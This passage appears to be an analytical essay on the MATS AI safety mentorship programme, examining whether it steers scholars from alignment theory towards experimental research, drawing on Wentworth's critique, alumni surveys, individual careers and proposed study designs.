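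In this model, the rates stay the same, people who stop leave the field, and nobody new arrives. If some of the Alices became Bobs, the mix would shift faster. New arrivals would limit the shift. If 100 people joined each group every round, the groups would eventually settle at 500 and about 167 people, or 75% and 25%. A programme could therefore preserve a minority of theorists by continuing to admit them, even if most left early.

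Admissions can also make a field lopsided without any later selection. If 90 experimenters and ten theorists enter and everyone has the same chance of continuing, the ratio stays at 90 to 10. MATS already had far more places for experimenters by 2024, so the small number of theorists among its successful scholars does not by itself support Wentworth. Supporting him would require evidence that theorists left at a higher rate than equally good experimenters.

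MATS could begin such a test with the records it probably has of who applied for extensions and who received grants. It could also classify each scholar's project at entry and again a year or two later. It would need to compare scholars whose mentors rated them similarly, then ask those who stopped whether they had run out of ideas, money or job openings. Only running out of ideas matches Alice's story.

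MATS would need to combine several cohorts, because one would be too small. Agent foundations and formal verification had about seven scholars in Winter 2023-24, so the difference between 80% and 40% of them continuing would be only two or three people. MATS would learn even more by offering some theorists two years of funding with no demand for early results and comparing them with theorists on ordinary grants.

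### Who can work on the hard problems

Wentworth blamed recruitment for much of the problem. He wrote that the field drew most of its newcomers from university effective altruism clubs, and that typical science and engineering undergraduates lack the knowledge to see how to approach the hardest problems. He thought people needed roughly the skill of a physics postdoc but not the degree, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself.

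A later reviewer objected that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. MATS's figures partly support the reviewer. In Winter 2023-24, 28% of scholars had or were studying for a PhD, and another 30% had or were studying for a master's degree, so most were beyond the undergraduate stage. But only 10% had finished a PhD, and Wentworth thought a doctorate in machine learning gave people less general technical skill than one in physics. The figures therefore do not show that many scholars met his standard.

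He explained in the discussion of the post that he valued physicists mostly for the range of applied mathematics they know. Someone with many mathematical tools is more likely to notice when an alignment problem resembles one that another field has solved. He believed people could learn most of this mathematics alone if they stayed motivated.

Another reader thought that the rarer quality was a willingness to stay confused. The reader noted that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of an idea to a result, and that Darwin also went years without publishable results on his main question. Someone replied that if good work can look like nothing for years, funders will struggle to decide whom to support. MATS has this problem too. If it stopped rewarding early results, it would still need some way to tell a patient theorist from someone who was stuck.

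### Replies to Wentworth

Wentworth's critics had a good reason to defend tractable work. The same reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth called searching under the streetlight was a correct preference for problems people can solve. Suppose a hard problem is ten times as valuable as an easy one, but a year's work is 50 times less likely to solve it. A year spent on the easy problem then has five times the expected value. Wentworth could reply that solving the easy problems has almost no value for aligning a system much more intelligent than people, so they wouldn't be worth working on however tractable they were. The two sides disagree mainly about that value, and none of MATS's measures estimates it.

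A reader who favoured theory argued more moderately that research on current methods is useful, but that so many people already do it that one more theorist would add more than one more experimenter. This would be a reason for MATS to protect its theory places even if most experiments have value.

Other critics defended experiments as a way to catch mistakes. In the discussion, one quoted Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, as saying that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Adam Shai, a theorist whose MATS stream combines mathematics with experiments on networks, thought that turning an idea into an experiment or a model helps to persuade other people and is one of the main ways for researchers to check themselves. He argued that theorists who disagree with mainstream research should show what is wrong with it or do better,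 and not settle into being permanent outsiders.

One critic rejected the example of Alice and Bob. The critic wrote that theoretical objections had not ruled out either eliciting latent knowledge or debate, and that researchers sometimes give up on a method at the first apparent obstacle. On this view, Alice may have been wrong to stop, and Bob may have been doing more than Wentworth acknowledged. Ethan Perez's scholars found that more persuasive debaters helped judges, which is some evidence in Bob's favour. But they did not test judges against a system far more capable than people, which is the case Wentworth cares about.

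Leo Gao, whom SERI had listed as a mentor in 2022, compared Wentworth with people who used to dismiss neural networks because they thought the networks learned only the surface of language and missed the essential problem. Those networks led to large advances. Gao also pointed out that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth replied that he could accept a field in which 90% of the work was poor, but he complained that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular.

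Gao's answer gives another reason to distrust early recognition. Many academics disliked GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and few people at first noticed an important paper on how models improve with scale. Both were empirical work, so a programme that judged scholars by early citations could miss good experiments as well as good theory.

The two agreed more than the post suggests. Wentworth thought that most interpretability research was poor, but that its incentives were not too bad. He said interpretability might plausibly handle the core problems of alignment if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have. Interpretability was the largest subject at MATS in Winter 2023-24. Even by Wentworth's standards, a move from theory to interpretability would lose less than a move to the rest of prosaic alignment.

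Theorists were divided over Wentworth's post. It praised the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, because they seemed able to make progress on hard problems. Kosoy liked the post, but Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped to organise the conference, called its dismissal of mainstream research unfair and uninformed. He thought that debate and other work on oversight were vitally important, and that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour probably influenced policy more than a long conceptual essay would. He also believed that theory was neglected and might be crucial, and he worried that insulting other researchers would make it harder to win support for theory.

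### Arguments from 2025 and 2026

LessWrong readers reviewed the post about a year later, in an annual vote on older posts. The reviewer who had defended tractability gave the post minus four points and noted that the field was still growing, including its work on agent foundations. That growth is compatible with Wentworth's argument, because theory can gain people while its share of the field falls. The reviewer did agree with him that AI companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy. If a programme counts job offers from those companies as success, its measure of success will partly depend on what they consider useful research.

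Another reviewer, who gave the post plus four, found the account of Carol insightful and agreed that recruitment was a problem. But this reviewer thought people with good enough taste could also do excellent alignment research by following their curiosity, without always starting from the danger and working backwards. MATS asked scholars, in its research plan, to start from the danger in almost exactly this way, so the plan could penalise a curious theorist and a curious experimenter equally.

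In a later discussion of MATS, a reader suggested that mentors had come to value coding and machine-learning experiments more than an understanding of the main problems. Someone replied that of the five mentors listed under "agency" in the latest round, two worked on AI agents, one worked on consciousness and welfare, and only Richard Ngo and one other studied what agency is. The same person recalled about six mentors in that area in an early cohort. The count is rough, and it doesn't show whether any decline was due to MATS's measures or to other causes, such as theorists leaving for their own reasons.

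In *What just happened?*, Ngo criticises the reasoning behind much alignment research. He argues that people can nearly always imagine a future in which their favourite project does some good. If the field asks them to justify research by its consequences, those who want money, influence or a sense of purpose will find a justification. He was writing about AI companies, but the theory of change that MATS asks for is also a justification of this kind, and was worth 40 of the 100 marks.

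Ngo contrasts this with MIRI's approach. In 2015 Nate Soares said that MIRI's research was guided by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. A scholar guided by that question might identify an excellent problem but have little to say about how solving it would make a particular AI system safer. That scholar could lose a large part of the 40 marks under MATS's marking scheme.

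One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project to let language models browse the internet. He remembers its leader arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up, which persuaded several researchers concerned with alignment to join. ChatGPT later inherited much of the project's code. Another example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback. People preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times as large. By most measures this was excellent empirical research, but Ngo thinks work of this kind did more to speed up AI than to make it safe. Paul Christiano, who had worked on training with human feedback, has argued that such training was not very important to ChatGPT's success.

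Even if Ngo is right about those projects, MATS shouldn't necessarily fund more theory. One early contributor to agent foundations told him that the subject had little connection to the AI systems companies were building, and called it an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy. Another reader doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence could have a simple theory like those in physics, and thought studying human intelligence would be more relevant. The reply was that physics and biology had also looked too complicated before Newton and Darwin, though some fields have never found such a theory.

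## What former scholars went on to do

In September 2024 MATS published a survey of its first four cohorts. Of the 72 people who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Neither the published categories nor MATS's later figures separate theorists from experimenters.

### The missing replies

The survey got replies from 46% of the people in the four cohorts, which implies that the cohorts had about 157 people. This fits the 149 scholars in the three full cohorts plus a handful in the trial. About 35 of those who replied had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and 21 were independent, for a total of about 56 people in alignment. The survey doesn't show what the other 85 or so people, who did not reply, were doing.

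If none of the 85 worked on alignment, the share for all four cohorts was 56/157, or about 36%. If all of them did, it was 141/157, or about 90%. In general, if *q* is the share of the 85 who worked on alignment,

overall share = (56 + 85*q*) / 157.

If *q* is one half, the result is 63%. The true figure was probably below the 78% among people who replied, because someone who has left the field has less reason to answer a survey from MATS, but we can't tell from the replies how far below.

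"Independent research" is also hard to interpret, since it can mean a two-year grant or a few months between jobs. About five months after the Winter 2023-24 extension ended, MATS followed up with the 36 scholars who had taken it, and 18 answered. Six were doing independent research, some of them while looking for a permanent post. Four were taking PhDs, and three had no work. Most had hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a large AI developer and done so, though one person had taken a technical job outside safety at a developer.

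The independent category probably matters more for theorists, who have fewer employers to choose from. Excluding it lowers the 2024 figure from 78% to 49% and may leave out a disproportionate number of theorists.

### How many work on capabilities

Critics worry that programmes like MATS accidentally train people for capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. MATS staff and readers have given several figures for how many former scholars went on to do this work.

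| Figure | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% of former scholars | spring 2024 | people MATS had surveyed by then |
| 1.4% of former scholars | September 2024 | one of 72 replies |
| 3 for every 100 in safety | after September 2024 | a reader's calculation, 1.4% divided by 49% |
| 1 for every 8 in safety | later | MATS's records of careers over time |

The first three are compatible. Kidd did not say how many replies the 3.7% was based on, but it would fit one person in 27, two in 54 or three in 81. He also mentioned a former scholar who had joined a capabilities team at a large developer and moved to safety projects as soon as possible. One such move could account for much of the difference between 3.7% and 1.4%.

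The last figure is much less favourable. If 80% of former scholars work in safety, a ratio of eight to one would mean another 10% work in capabilities, about seven times the share in the 2024 survey. MATS has not explained the gap, but career records can include people who don't answer surveys. A quick outside estimate, based on 647 people from nine fellowships, put about 4.5% at large AI developers outside their safety teams. Only 218 of the 647 were from MATS, so the estimate does not establish which figure is right for MATS.

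All these counts rest on the assumption that an alignment job is good for safety. One reader objected that methods for controlling today's models could speed up capabilities and still fail on a system far more intelligent than people. If so, some empirical researchers on safety teams may be helping to build the systems they worry about, and the kind of alignment work former scholars do would matter a great deal. The reader thought MATS mostly worked on controlling today's models but did not think this was obviously a mistake.

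### The 80% figure and the 2025 survey

When MATS opened applications for its ninth cohort, it said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. About 300 people had taken part by then, so 80% would be roughly 240 people. Its Summer 2026 call gave about 80% for alumni in general, with no cutoff date. In a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd applied the 80% to all 446 former scholars, or about 357 people. Both versions can be right only if the 2025 scholars found such work about as often as earlier ones.

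Kidd first described these as permanent jobs, then explained that some of the people were independent researchers with grants. Theorists fare better under this definition than they would in a count of salaried jobs. He also said about 98% had some kind of employment.

The unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS selection data also covers a third-quarter 2025 survey of former scholars. The survey received 123 replies, from about 28% of everyone who had taken part in MATS, and the analysis uses 106 of them. The table combines each cohort with its extension and converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

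| Cohort | Replies | Published since MATS | At an AI safety organisation | At a large AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 30 | 22 | 28 | 22 |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 12 | 32 | 31 |
| Total | 106 | 68 (64%) | 101 (95%) | 86 (81%) |

The last two columns are hard to believe. Summer 2025 scholars finished on 22 August, so they had at most a few weeks to find a job before the quarter ended. Yet the table lists 31 of the 33 as working at a large developer, the highest share of any cohort. The columns may count something other than current employers, such as organisations a person had worked with. The written summary also puts the share at safety organisations at "50–80%+", which is lower than the table's figure for any cohort.

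The publication column is more plausible, since recent scholars have had less time to publish. According to the analysis, people with successful careers were more likely to respond, so even this column probably makes the programme look more successful than it was.

Survey respondents also reported how MATS had helped them. Thirty-two named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common single answer, although according to the written summary, people named skills less often than connections and credentials. The 21 references are direct evidence that mentors can affect a scholar's career after the programme ends.

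The 2025 results cover publications, funding and types of employer, but not whether people do theory or experiments. Employers are a poor guide to this. Someone at ARC probably does theory, but a university or a grant can support either kind of work, and a large developer may employ a few people who mainly write arguments. According to Kidd in The Cognitive Revolution interview, MATS redrew its tracks to reflect the process of research and the type of person who does it, so a future survey could easily fill this gap by asking people which track best describes their current work.

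### Nine careers

Individual careers show some of what the surveys miss. The table covers four former scholars who published work with Hubinger or Nanda in the first two full cohorts, and five people who did what Kidd called "empirical agent foundations" at MIRI. The first four are easy to trace because they published and did well. The other five are the people Kidd named in 2024, and their research programme had ended.

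| Person | Earlier work | Later work | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilal Chughtai | interpretability, with Nanda | interpretability at Google DeepMind | stayed with experiments |
| Wes Gurnee | interpretability, with Nanda | interpretability at Anthropic | stayed with experiments |
| Marius Hobbhahn | interpretability, with Hubinger | tests for deception at Apollo Research | new subject, still experiments |
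| Johannes Treutlein | theorems about predictions, with Hubinger | experiments on language models, later at Anthropic | theory to experiments |
| Jeremy Gillen | agent foundations at MIRI | agent foundations | stayed with theory |
| Peter Barnett | agent foundations at MIRI | technical governance at MIRI | theory to governance |
| Vivek Hebbar | agent foundations at MIRI | AI control at Redwood Research | towards experiments |
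| James Lucassen | agent foundations at MIRI | AI control at Redwood Research | towards experiments |
| Thomas Kwa | agent foundations at MIRI | measuring AI abilities at METR | towards experiments |

Four of the nine former scholars moved towards experiments, and none moved from experiments to proofs. A hand-picked group of nine can't show how common either move is, but their careers suggest some causes of the move towards experiments.

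Nanda's two scholars kept both his subject and his methods. He may have influenced them strongly, or he may have chosen people who already liked studying the insides of neural networks. Treutlein is a more interesting case because he began with proofs and then changed methods, as his mentor Hubinger had. He may have followed Hubinger's example, but large developers were hiring experimenters at the time, and a good mathematician could have made the same move without encouragement.

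The MIRI group's later moves are harder to explain by mentorship or selection. Its members shared a subject and an employer, but they went on to control, evaluations, governance and more theory. Their old programme had closed, so at least some had to find something new. In Wentworth's example, Alice leaves theory for governance because she is stuck, whereas Barnett moved to governance after his employer changed direction. A survey that recorded only the job each person left and the job they took would not distinguish between these cases.

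People also moved from experimental work to governance. Lisa Thiergart, who had worked with Turner on steering language models, joined Barnett in MIRI's new governance research. Other former scholars stayed close to experiments but moved to a different kind of organisation. By spring 2024, Alan Cooney and Max Kaufmann were at the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government.

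The theorists who kept working on theory usually had someone to fund a long project. One was the researcher hired to work on Vanessa Kosoy's agenda. Others founded organisations. The Cognitive Revolution asked Kidd whether MATS could produce Connectors, the hiring study's name for people who link theory with experiments. Kidd named Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded Timaeus, and Paul Riechers, who co-founded Simplex, and added Hobbhahn "to some extent". Timaeus and Simplex each grew out of a mathematical idea about neural networks, and both run experiments. These founders came closest to moving towards theory, but none of them gave up experiments for proofs.

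Very few people can found an organization to pursue a theory. MATS says that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni co-founded an active safety or security start-up, which would be about 30 people. Several of its examples are companies built around products or tests, so probably only a few of the 30 founded one to pursue a theory.

Even the 2021 trial, which was meant to produce theorists, did not reliably do so. According to Kidd, about five people took part in its research phase. He was one of them, and went on to run the programme. Another, Cameron Berg, now runs neuroscience-inspired research at AE Studio, a company that also supports unusual alignment projects.

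### Which came first, the job or the research?

Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI led the career-fair ranking from Winter 2023-24, but it is hard to separate scholars' own interests from the programme's effects. Kidd attributed the ranking to most scholars working on agendas for which the large developers had world-leading teams. The reader who worked in AI policy replied that the causation probably ran both ways. Scholars may want to work at a large developer because they like its research, or choose that research because they want the job.

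The ranking showed only loosely where scholars wanted to work. MATS had asked which organisations should come to the career fair, and a scholar might want to question Anthropic's staff without wanting to join them. MATS staff also thought they had forgotten to offer Microsoft as a choice. The ranking could not include organisations that scholars were planning to found, since these could not attend the fair.

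The results were similar to those from the previous summer's fair, apart from government institutes, which had not existed then. Most of the winter mentors were new, but the scholars' preferences apparently changed little, which is slight evidence against the idea that individual mentors created those preferences. However, most of the new mentors were also experimenters, and MATS had chosen both groups of scholars in much the same way.

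Some readers suspected that money and status explained the ranking. Kidd answered with mentors' ratings of "value alignment", or how much a scholar was motivated by reducing the risks from AI. The median was eight out of ten, and 85% of scholars received at least six. A five meant the scholar was partly motivated but might change focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. One reader was not reassured, because many of the mentors had themselves chosen to work at or closely with large developers.

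Kidd then found that mentors at large developers gave lower ratings on average (7.3) than other mentors (8.0). Among scholars rated five or lower, 63% had a mentor at a large developer, compared with 27% of those rated six or higher. The mentors at developers may have been stricter, or their streams may have attracted more scholars who cared mainly about their careers. Kidd thought both were probably true, while his critic thought the second was much more likely. If the critic was right, some scholars chose a kind of research for the job it could lead to before their mentors had taught them anything.

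Nanda's defence of the ranking assumed that scholars would want to stay in the field they had studied at MATS. In his experience they often did, but not always. The careers above fit his remark, though the pattern could also arise because people chose their field before applying.

### Ways a mentor can influence a career

In Summer 2023, scholars' ratings of their own knowledge of the main alignment agendas rose by an average of 1.75 points out of ten, but two scholars' ratings fell by a point. MATS suggested that these two had rated themselves inconsistently or had realised how much they did not know. A former scholar offered another explanation, saying that he might really have come to understand the other agendas less well because MATS had led him to concentrate on a few areas and read less widely. MATS staff replied that scholars had first rated themselves just after a broad introductory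 course and could have forgotten parts of it.

Scholars who come away with a narrower view of the field could stay with their mentor's kind of work even if the mentor doesn't pressure them to. Someone who spends a summer training models may never find out that an open question in agent foundations suits them. Still, the average rating rose, and nobody has tested whether the scholars whose views narrowed most were also the least likely to change subject.

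Mentors can also provide the next job. MATS noted that funding became less of an obstacle over the Summer 2023 programme but more of one over the winter programme. It suggested that this was because fewer winter mentors had hired their scholars immediately afterwards. A mentor with a team and a budget can keep a scholar on the same research for years. Large developers have more jobs to offer than most theorists do. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, while the whole field was growing by about 25% a year.

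Those jobs could draw people towards experiments regardless of who mentored them. A theorist who learns to run experiments to find work may have been influenced more by the labour market than by their mentor.

There is also direct evidence that many scholars had chosen their path before they reached MATS. They had to pick a stream and pass a selection task that resembled the work. In the outside count of fellowship careers, 33 of the 218 people from MATS had already done another fellowship, and 15 did one afterwards. Seven had moved directly between MATS and ARENA, a course in machine-learning engineering for alignment researchers. Anyone who took ARENA first had probably decided to do experimental work before meeting a MATS mentor.

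A programme that only sorted people could still change their careers. Kidd has argued that many rejected applicants are very capable researchers or engineers who cannot find anything better, and that independent research is worse for them. If so, an experimenter might become a successful researcher only because MATS offered them a place, even if their mentor did not influence their choice of experiments over theory.

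### A comparison that could separate the two

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two years after MATS, 90% of people from empirical streams mostly do experiments, compared with 30% of people from theory streams. Part of this 60-percentage-point difference would exist even if the streams had no influence, because different kinds of people join them.

To divide it up, someone would need to know what the empirical scholars would have done after a theory stream. If 75% of them would still have ended up doing experiments, then

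90 − 30 = (90 − 75) + (75 − 30).

The first bracket is the stream's effect on those scholars, 15 points, and the second is the difference that already existed between the two groups, 45 points. If the missing figure were 40% instead of 75%, the stream would account for 50 points and prior differences for only 10. Surveys of former scholars cannot provide this figure because each person attended only one kind of stream at a time.

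To study how a stream affects scholars' later work, MATS could compare applicants who had offers from both a theory stream and an empirical one. Both mentors thought these applicants could do the work, so ability would explain less of any later difference. But the applicants would still have chosen between the offers, and someone who turned down Anthropic for ARC probably already liked proofs. MATS could ask applicants to rate their interest in each kind of work before sending offers, then compare people with similar ratings.

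The programme's ranked lists might allow a fairer comparison. Two applicants might both put a theory stream first and an empirical stream second. If the theory stream has two places and ranks these applicants second and third, the higher-ranked one joins it and the other goes to the empirical stream. They had the same preferences and a theorist judged them almost equal, so their later work should differ mainly because of the streams they joined. MATS should have some of the necessary records from Summer 2026, when it used such lists to make offers.

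Even a small difference in rank may reflect something a mentor noticed. If mentors were willing to mark some candidates as tied, MATS could remove this problem by drawing lots between them.

The main difficulty would be finding enough people. Suppose the true rates of doing experiments later were 80% after an empirical stream and 50% after a theory stream. A standard calculation for comparing two groups gives the number needed in each:

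*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 36.

With 36 people in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If each round produced four suitable pairs and MATS ran three rounds a year, as Kidd said it would in 2026, collecting enough pairs would take three years, and seeing what the last of them did would take another two. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 80% versus 70%, would require about 290 people in each group by the same formula, far more than the Theory track is likely to supply.

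Comparing accepted applicants with people left on the waiting list would be quicker, because there are more of them. It would show whether MATS helps people enter the field, but not whether a theory mentor makes them theorists.

Even the paired comparison would measure the effect of the whole stream, because a scholar who joins ARC gets different colleagues, a different project and different references as well as a different mentor. The pooled Anthropic stream could help isolate the mentor's effect, because its scholars do not know who will supervise them until the second week. But they choose among projects, so MATS would have to compare scholars who wanted the same project and ended up with different supervisors. This would show how much a mentor affects a scholar's later subject, but not what would make an experimenter turn to theory, because all of these scholars would be running experiments.
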